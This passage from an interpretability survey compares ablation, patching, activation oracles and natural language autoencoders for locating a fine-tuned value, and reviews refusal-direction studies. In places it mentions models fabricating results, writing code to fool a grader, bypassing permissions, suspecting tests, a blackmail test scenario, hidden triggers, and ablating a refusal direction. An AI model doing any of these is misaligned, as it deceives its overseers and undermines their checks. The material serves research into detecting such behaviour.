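The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through that direction, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the direction contributes −1 in the untouched model, where λ = 1, and so works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. The direction follows the same rule throughout, but an experimenter who compared only those two points would think that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight.

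Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of at most 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Directions that the weights connected more closely to the core tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. This is consistent with a coupling built into the weights, but the connection measure predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about as well as its slope.

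The straight lines are evidence against a backup that switches on only past some threshold. They are weaker evidence for a strictly linear rule, because many smooth curves look straight over a short range, and the response levels off beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues also picked the later directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to other directions may not hold elsewhere. The main experiments used one task with a single-word answer, and a value that shapes a whole paragraph of advice could behave differently.

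The thrift team faces the same practical problem under either account. Suppose a neuron adds 6 to the model's score for the cheaper option and later components respond by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron also stops that subtraction, so the score falls by only 4, which understates the neuron's contribution. Measuring the later components again with the neuron removed would reveal the difference.

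### Directions that work through an inactive pathway

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting that the model was using something it wasn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patching along a direction d, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along d. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input x. The network computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

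The third number carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but never affects the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third number unchanged.

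The same thing happens when we project out v. For an input of 5, the hidden numbers (5, 0, 5) become (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is −5 + 5 = 0. Deleting the third number would also give 0. An experimenter who saw only the output couldn't tell whether they had removed the signal or cancelled it with something new.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the two-name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which fits a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

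| What they patched | In the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept much more of its effect, but its disconnected part is only approximate, because it is defined as what three important later heads don't read.

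The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later. A fitted direction can draw on any of these disconnected dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual stream is safer because everything earlier layers have written at that token must pass through it.

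In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it is faulty because it also classifies a faithful direction as an illusion. In the copying network, the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

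That figure depends on the length of the remainder. If we rescale the remainder to length one, it moves the output all the way to 5, although the reply predicts that rescaling will make the gap larger. But rescaling has the same effect on the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has only one output and the parts of both directions that affect it lie along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here with either calculation. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this example artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap them.

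The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without flipping the answer alone, because several components may contribute to it. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection on a second task, recalling facts, because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Neither group disputes that patching a direction inside the MLP had an effect that patching the whole MLP did not, and this alone makes the direction poor evidence of location.

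*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose switching inputs changes an activation by (1, 0), but the output equals the activation's second number. Patching everything has no effect, while patching along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the output by 0.5 and patching along (1, −1) changes it by −0.5.

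Inside the network, directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) have a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most sites, including some where whole-activation patching had no significant effect. In tests on fourteen models, much of this excess came from the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Changing the objective to target the effect of patching the whole activation removed most of the excess.

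The thrift team computes its direction from averages rather than searching for the largest effect, so it is less exposed to this problem. The team can still use the check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. For each question, they would replace the tuned model's whole activation at layer 20 with the original model's and, in a separate run, reset only the part along d to its value in the original model. If resetting d alone removes more thrifty choices than replacing the whole activation, the extra drop isn't evidence that the tuned model carries more of its thrift along d.

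### Undoing the change made by training

None of these removals shows where fine-tuning stored the value. If the team trained the model with a low-rank adapter, they can switch the adapter's update off in one range of layers and leave it on elsewhere. With ordinary fine-tuning, they can copy the original weights back into those layers. Invented results might be:

| Layers | Adapter off only here (of 20) | Adapter on only here (of 20) |
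|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 10 | 14 |
| 9–16 | 14 | 11 |
| 17–24 | 16 | 9 |
| 25–32 | 17 | 9 |

The model's thrift requires the update in layers 1 to 8, and that part of the update produces some thrift by itself. This is compatible with the projection results, where d mattered from layer 20 upwards, because a change in an early layer can determine what later layers write. The comparison needs an equal-size control, since training may have changed some layers more than others. Switching off the early updates also gives the later updates inputs they never had during training, which could account for part of the drop in thrift.

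Weight patching tests one head or neuron at a time. After copying a component's weights from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, Sun and colleagues measured how closely an internal activation pointed along the task vector:

effect = (similarity after copying − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.5 in the tuned model and 0.26 after copying, the component has restored 0.06 of the 0.3 gap, or 20%.

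Their version of activation patching uses the same input and score as weight patching, but copies the component's activation instead of its weights. A copied activation includes the effects of the tuned model's earlier layers, whereas a component with copied weights gets its input from the base model's earlier layers. This would explain why activation patching pointed to middle-layer heads and weight patching to shallow neurons.

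On the task of answering in capital letters, removing a fairly small group of neurons caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Removing neurons one at a time would have missed this group. The thrift team should therefore remove groups of increasing size before concluding that a layer's neurons don't matter.

Another test used the model's written answers instead of the task vector. The researchers copied only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, which recovered a substantial part of its instruction-following performance. Components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching, which supports the claim that weight patching comes closer to the source, at least for following instructions.

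The neuron rankings are less certain in larger models. Testing every neuron exactly in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours, so when screening many neurons, the researchers estimated each one's effect from gradients, which took six seconds. The estimates recovered about 80% of the top 1,000 neurons from exact testing in that model, but only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one.

Weight patching also finds only what differs between two models. The original model already contained information about prices and saving money, and fine-tuning may have done little more than connect that information to its recommendations. In that case, the weights used to evaluate costs would be the same in both models, and copying them across would change nothing.

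## What natural-language readers show about location

Steering and ablation test a direction or component that the team has already chosen. A natural-language reader takes the whole activation as input, so its output could mention thrift even if the team had never computed a thrift direction. But the output could also mention thrift because the question was about prices, or because language models tend to produce a plausible answer whatever the input. To locate a value with a reader, a team has to rule out both of these explanations at every layer it tests.

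### Early readers

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, were early attempts to have a model put activations into words. They copy an activation from one text into the model's processing of another, for instance at the blank in "The topic of ___ is", and let the model continue. Neither method trains the model for this task, and ordinary training never places a middle-layer activation in such a position. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that models without this training answered yes/no questions about activations at close to chance. They suspect the cause is sensitivity to the prompt's format rather than a basic inability.

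LatentQA, also from 2024, adds training. It generated conversations in which an instruction told the assistant to behave in some way, such as acting like a pirate. It then recorded activations from these conversations and trained a model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The right answers were known because the instructions specified the behavior.

### Activation oracles

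An activation oracle is a LatentQA reader with broader training. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. In 64,000, the oracle answers questions about an instruction, as in LatentQA. In 336,000, it answers yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, it predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These need no labels, so they can come from any text.

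The oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study) with a low-rank adapter. To use it, a researcher runs the target model on some text and records the activations at one layer and one or more tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

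h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation. This is the steering formula with c = 1, a much stronger push than the thrift team used, but the oracle has learned to read it. From there the oracle answers the question as it would any other.

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ is called norm matching. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, norm matching rescales v = (0, 20) to (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). A shorter v = (0, 2) gives the same result. Norm matching lets one oracle read layers whose activations have very different lengths, but the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length.

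When the thrift team wants to read what fine-tuning changed, the full activation can hide a small change. In the earlier example, fine-tuning moved an activation of length 50 by only 1, which is easy to miss. The team can instead subtract the original model's activation from the tuned model's and give the oracle the difference, which norm matching enlarges to full strength. Karvonen and colleagues did this, and the oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning from activations on an unrelated prompt. But norm matching also enlarges noise. At a layer where training changed almost nothing, the oracle would receive an equally strong vector with very little meaning, so the team should record the difference's original length alongside the oracle's answer.

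### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody has those answers for most of what a model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by judging a description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

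A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h, rescaled to length one, and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. The verbaliser's reward is the negative squared error:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

If h = (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it outputs (1, 0) from another, the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor also trains on the new descriptions, so the two improve together.

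Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on Claude's summaries of what a model might be attending to in a text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also checked for a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information the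 reconstructor uses seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The reward also affects which parts of an activation the verbaliser mentions. After rescaling, the thrift team's shift of 1 in an activation of length 50 becomes 0.02. Leaving thrift out of the description would add about 0.0004 to the squared error, less than a thousandth of the 0.5 in the example above. Unless thrift also changes other parts of the activation, training barely rewards the verbaliser for mentioning it.

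### Using a reader to locate a value

A single description is weak evidence of location. To map where the value sits, the team has to read activations from several layers and tokens in the same way and compare the results. With an oracle, they ask the same question each time. With an NLA, they collect the descriptions and have another model judge whether each one mentions favouring the cheaper option, without telling it which layer or token the description came from.

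The thrift team reads the last token of each of the 20 test questions, before the model has answered. They do this in both the tuned and the original model. Invented results might look like this:

| Layer | Tuned model: descriptions that mention favouring the cheaper option (of 20) | Original model, same questions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 28 | 12 | 9 |

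Every question involves money, which would explain why the reader often mentions cheapness in a model without the trained value. The original model scores nearly the same as the tuned model at layer 12, so the tuned model's score there isn't good evidence that thrift has started to appear. At layer 20, the gap between the models is too large to be likely by chance. Both models have received the same text up to this token, so the text can't explain the gap either. The results don't show that layer 20 is better than layer 28, since scores of 17 and 12 out of 20 could easily come from the same underlying rate.

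The gap could also arise because any fine-tuning makes the activations unfamiliar to the reader. The team could test this by training another copy of the original model on the same number of exchanges about clothes and cooking, but without the preference for cheaper options. If the reader's descriptions also mention cheapness 17 times for that model, the preference isn't causing the gap.

### Reading a layer the reader was not trained on

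Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the target model. In the thrift team's 32-layer model, these would be layers 8, 16 and 24, none of which are in the team's grid. An NLA normally learns from one layer. A low score at a layer the reader wasn't trained on could therefore mean that the value is absent there, or that the reader can't read that layer.

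In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the way up. They gave it activations from other layers of models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the 20 secret words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. These six may not be typical, but they show that a reader's best layer can differ from the one it was trained on.

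They also added vectors for 58 concepts to the model's activations at layer 12 and had the NLA describe the activations at later points. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the added concept more often at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24.

The concept may still have been present at layer 24. The injected vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but activations get longer in later layers, so the vector makes up a smaller part of them. The NLA rescales every activation to length one, so it would receive a weaker signal of the concept.

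These results are more useful when a reader succeeds than when it fails. If an NLA trained on layer 24 finds thrift at layer 12, its lack of training on layer 12 can't explain the success. If it finds nothing at layer 4, the team has learned very little. To check whether the reader works at layer 4, they could add a known vector there and see whether the reader's output mentions it, much as *STEERCHECK* inserts known directions to find out what a steering test can detect. The length of the added vector matters. Bazzani and Mossing's standard test used vectors as long as a typical activation at the layer being tested, but the thrift shift was only one-fiftieth as long, so a reader could pass that test at every layer and still be unable to detect thrift at any of them.

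To address this, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that receives all 28 layers from 8 to 35 at once. It was better than the ordinary NLA at finding secrets that were clearest in early layers, and did about as well or better on their other tests. A later version also receives a weighted mixture of the activations at earlier tokens. These changes help show whether a model has a secret, but make it harder to tell where the secret is. If the description mentions thrift, that information could have come from any of the 28 layers. The thrift team would do better with a separate reader for each layer, all trained for the same length of time on the same text.

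### Concentrated and spread-out information

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In the secret-word models, the NLA's output included the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Another test used conversations in which Qwen3-8B couldn't complete a clerical task and made up a result, such as a licence status, without saying so. The NLA's output was about equally likely to mention the fabrication at any token of the made-up text.

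Bazzani and Mossing measured this difference by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and giving the NLA the average. With a window of 16, information present at only one token shrinks to a sixteenth of its strength, while information present at all 16 keeps its full strength and unrelated details average out. As the window grew, the NLA revealed fewer secret words but detected more fabrications, until the window was wider than the made-up text and detections fell.

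The thrift team can use the same test to plan an ablation. If mentions of thrift increase when the team averages over the last 16 tokens of the question, the information is probably spread across several tokens, and removing it from the last token alone may do little.

Averaging also saves computation. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. So most maps made with an NLA will cover only a sample of tokens, and a value concentrated at a token outside the sample won't appear on the map.

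### What the text alone gives away

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A reader could recover that text and then answer the question as any language model would, without extracting any information about the target model. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and called it text inversion. To test it, they fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the models prompts containing only a person's name. A reader that only recovered the prompt would get the name but none of the facts. Karvonen and colleagues report that LatentQA readers did only slightly better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

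Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test because the original data weren't public. They made up 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin, and fine-tuned models on biographies of them. They then read activations from prompts like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for an attribute. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader and about 14% for a fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

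The oracles therefore got some information that wasn't in the prompt, but not much from the open models. This may be partly because the facts weren't clearly represented at the tokens the oracle read. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored only 25% on a related dataset.

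The usual safeguard is a text-only baseline, in which a model answers the same question from the text without any activations. How hard this baseline is to beat depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, given either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from Qwen3-8B reading that text. Across 32 prompt wordings, Qwen was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

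Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has information it can't report when asked. Some of the improvement may instead come from the NLA's training, which has made it good at picking out and summarising whatever an activation suggests. A fairer baseline would give another copy of Qwen as much training in describing the text itself.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Some developers of oracles and NLAs have since tested whether these tools help explain ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30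 responses contained the mistake.

They then gave another model, the predictor, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or sparse-autoencoder features up to five times. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that worked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results on 1,294 edits for Gemma:

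| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse-autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and better prompts made no difference, and the result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

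The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma was asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch and looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The transcript-only predictor identified "xqc" as the default setting of another tool in the prompt and correctly predicted that changing this default would matter. The NLA's descriptions reasonably mentioned famous streamers, since xqc is one, but the predictor given these descriptions wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default was irrelevant.

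The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that affected it, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for explicit causal statements in the NLA descriptions the predictor requested, and found them for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues were more common, and appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

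So if a reader describes layer 20 as "looking for the cheaper option", the thrift team can't take that as evidence that the model chose the slow bus for that reason. The thrifty model is also a fairly easy case. Karvonen and colleagues point out that readers do well on narrowly fine-tuned models because the trained trait often shows up as content that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary model, the cause of a behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and a value that came from months of varied training may not stand out.

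In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours in the test were simple mistakes or odd choices, while developers use readers on more complicated cases, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Developers also often want to know what a model represented, rather than what would have happened with a different prompt. An accurate report that a model represented its action as concealment can be useful by itself.

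They don't think these differences justify causal claims. A developer's report that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on readers are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They also recommend that developers separate what a reader revealed from what was already visible in the transcript.

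Readers might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered, which is one of the main uses Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical about this use for individual behaviours. They described four odd behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models, without the NLA's explanations. For every behaviour, the models included the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Knowing the explanations may have led Karvonen and colleagues to describe the behaviours in a revealing way, which would make guessing look easier than it was at the time. But the test does show that a reader's surprising description should be compared with a few guesses from a model that has seen only the behaviour.

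### False claims and calibration

Natural-language readers often produce false claims about the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular historical work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the text. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

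Given these patterns, the thrift team can give more weight to "concerned with saving money" at six of the last ten tokens than to "wants to save £40 on a bicycle" at one. But nearby activations share much of their content, so the six mentions aren't independent observations. These checks also cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim about what the model favours by rereading the question, so a low rate of false claims about the text doesn't guarantee a low rate for claims about values.

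Oracles have an additional problem because the question can suggest an answer. If the team asks "Does the assistant prefer the cheaper option?", the oracle could guess "yes" from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One oracle, reading a conversation about getting past electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The team should therefore use several wordings, including some that suggest the opposite answer, and count only the differences between layers that hold across all of them.

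A reader is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles are not calibrated, because training never taught them to express uncertainty and they answer even when they have little to go on. Counting how often a reader mentions something doesn't give a calibrated confidence either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They applied it to 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They warn that flagging 20% of responses doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

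In this experiment, the reader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. The reader had probably picked up the topic, and a thrift reader could make the same mistake with any question about prices. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion in more responses than the reader flagged. The 50 tokens usually didn't include the sentence where the model mentioned its suspicion, and the NLA's descriptions of even the tokens right next to that sentence showed no sign of it.

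Flagging a response because of a single description also makes false alarms accumulate. If each description has a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning thrift, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 descriptions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A team that searches many layers and tokens for any mention of thrift will almost certainly find one, so it needs to run the same search on the original model for comparison.

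### What a reader may leave out

Longer training can make an NLA better at finding some things and worse at finding others. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs and found that every score improved quickly over the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of training, but they got worse at identifying the period of a book and at naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They attribute this to the limited space in a description, where details that help to rebuild the activation gradually replace those that would interest a person. Two NLAs trained on the same layer for different lengths of time could therefore produce different maps of the same model.

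Some scores hardly changed after the first 100 rounds, whatever Bazzani and Mossing adjusted. One of these measured whether the NLA could detect that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, which would also explain why the tools didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits. If so, no reader of activations at that site could do much better.

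Training a reader to be more accurate can make it miss concepts. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds with an extra reward from a judge model, which compared each description with the text and several continuations of it. The NLAs then made substantially fewer false claims about the text, but they also became less sensitive to injected concepts. When the team applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

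An injected concept has no basis in the text, so a reader that has learned to stay close to the text may leave it out. The same could happen to a trained value. Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so mentioning thrift isn't directly penalized. But the reward still favors using that space for claims the judge can verify. The thrift team should therefore measure both a reader's sensitivity to planted concepts and its rate of false claims, because either score could improve while the other gets worse.

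Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the speculative concern that some information might be impossible for a reader to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations, and a reader made from a copy of that model could have the same limitation. They haven't found this to be an obstacle in their own audits, though they couldn't have counted anything their tools missed.

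A linear probe can partly check whether a reader's output leaves out information that is in the activations. Suppose the output doesn't mention thrift at layer 12, but a probe trained on the same activations can tell the tuned model from the original on new questions. If a probe can't also tell the original from the control model, which was trained on clothes and cooking without thrift, then the information about thrift is present at layer 12 and the output has left it out. If the probe can't tell the tuned model from the original either, thrift may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

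## Steering and ablation tried on the same value

Steering and ablation can agree on the direction, the layer, or the heads and neurons involved, but agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Researchers have most often run both interventions on refusal, which is easy to score and which developers train in on purpose, though it may be a habit rather than a value.

### One direction for refusal

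In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors from harmful and harmless requests. Adding one of these vectors made models refuse harmless requests, and projecting out its direction suppressed refusal of harmful ones. Many later studies start from this result.

Some of the agreement comes from how they chose the direction. They had a mean-difference vector for each layer and token position, and picked one partly by how well it worked in both interventions. They would have passed over a candidate that steered well but made no difference when removed. This selection couldn't have produced a direction that does both jobs if none existed, so the central finding stands. But the finding doesn't show that separate searches for the best steering direction and the best ablation direction would have found the same direction.

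The thrift team could run those two searches on separate halves of the practice questions. On one half, they would look for the vector that makes the original model thriftiest, and on the other, the vector whose removal most reduces the tuned model's thrift. A cosine of 0.9 between the two vectors would be good evidence that both methods depend on one direction, provided that two randomly chosen candidates usually have a much lower cosine. If the cosine were 0.2, the team would have two directions to explain.

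Arditi and colleagues also used different layers for the two interventions, adding the direction at one layer but removing it at all of them. Removing it everywhere stops later layers from restoring it, but the results then support only a shared direction and don't show whether refusal depends on the layer where steering works.

### Noticing harm and refusing

A direction built from harmful and harmless requests could represent refusal or the judgement that a request is harmful. Suppose a model detects harm first and refuses because of it. Adding the harm direction would then make the model refuse a harmless request, and removing it would stop the model from refusing a harmful one. A direction for refusal itself would give the same results, so we can't tell from the agreement between steering and ablation which step we have found.

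*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judging an instruction harmful from refusing it by measuring both. Steering along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing which instructions they judged harmful.

Thrift has the same structure, because a model has to notice prices before it can prefer low ones. A direction for noticing prices might well pass both tests. The team's question about which option costs less can therefore help identify such a direction, as well as check for side effects. If steering makes the model thriftier and also changes its answers about which option is cheaper, the direction probably belongs to an earlier step than the value.

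### How many directions refusal takes

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions both interventions need. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction is enough to both induce and suppress it, and extra directions add almost nothing. They tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a response as a success only if it was also coherent.

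The tests covered two kinds of refusal. In one, the model declines a harmful request because of its safety training. In the other, it follows an instruction to decline everything, even a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. The wording of the two can be almost identical.

Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models, but refusal on command involved more than one dimension, and steering and ablation gave different results for it. In Llama, adding more directions stopped helping after about three, and removing even five barely reduced refusal. In Qwen, removing directions affected refusal but also made the text incoherent. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress refusal on command, so a "refusal direction" found from harmful requests would be the wrong site for refusal on command.

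Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal on command has a richer geometry. That may be right, but they also took the two sets of directions from different token positions. They compared activations at the last token of a request for safety refusal, but at the last token of a finished answer for refusal on command. Ye and colleagues got much weaker steering vectors from the end of the answer. Ablating the five directions might therefore have failed because they were poor, even if ablating one good direction would have worked. Wang and colleagues also ablated only the middle third of the layers and left the instruction to refuse in the prompt, so later layers might have rebuilt the signal from it.

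The extraction method also mattered. Wang and colleagues tried three methods for safety refusal, and all three worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis (PCA) failed in Llama. PCA subtracts the average from the data and finds the direction in which the remainder varies most. Suppose two pairs of requests give the activation differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is the mean-difference vector. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the component the pairs share. Something like this may have happened in Llama. The success of all three methods in Qwen fits the earlier evidence that many vectors can steer about equally well.

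### The route of an added vector

Different vectors that have the same effect may be acting through the same components. To find those components, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, treated a model as a network of connections, each carrying the output of one attention block or MLP to the input of a later one. They steered refusal at a layer near the middle of three small models and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the effect. Then they kept the most important connections at their steered values and reset the rest to their unsteered values.

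About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3 8B were enough to preserve 85% of the steering effect. The remaining connections preserved almost none of it.

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues repeated this with two more vectors trained to produce the desired responses. The cosines between the three vectors ranged from only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared roughly 90% of their connections. Two random sets, each with a tenth of all connections, would share about 10%. Each vector also kept most of its effect when the researchers confined it to a circuit found with another vector, whereas random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect. The circuits therefore overlap far more than the vectors' directions do, and comparing only the vectors would have suggested a disagreement about location when there was very little.

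They also examined how the vector affects attention. An attention head computes which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Freezing the choice of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by 8.83% on average, while freezing what the heads copy reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mostly by changing what the heads copy. When the team translated the vector's contribution through individual heads into vocabulary, they found words about both harm and refusal, such as "malignant" and "forbidden". In this respect, harm and refusal look less separate than they did in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

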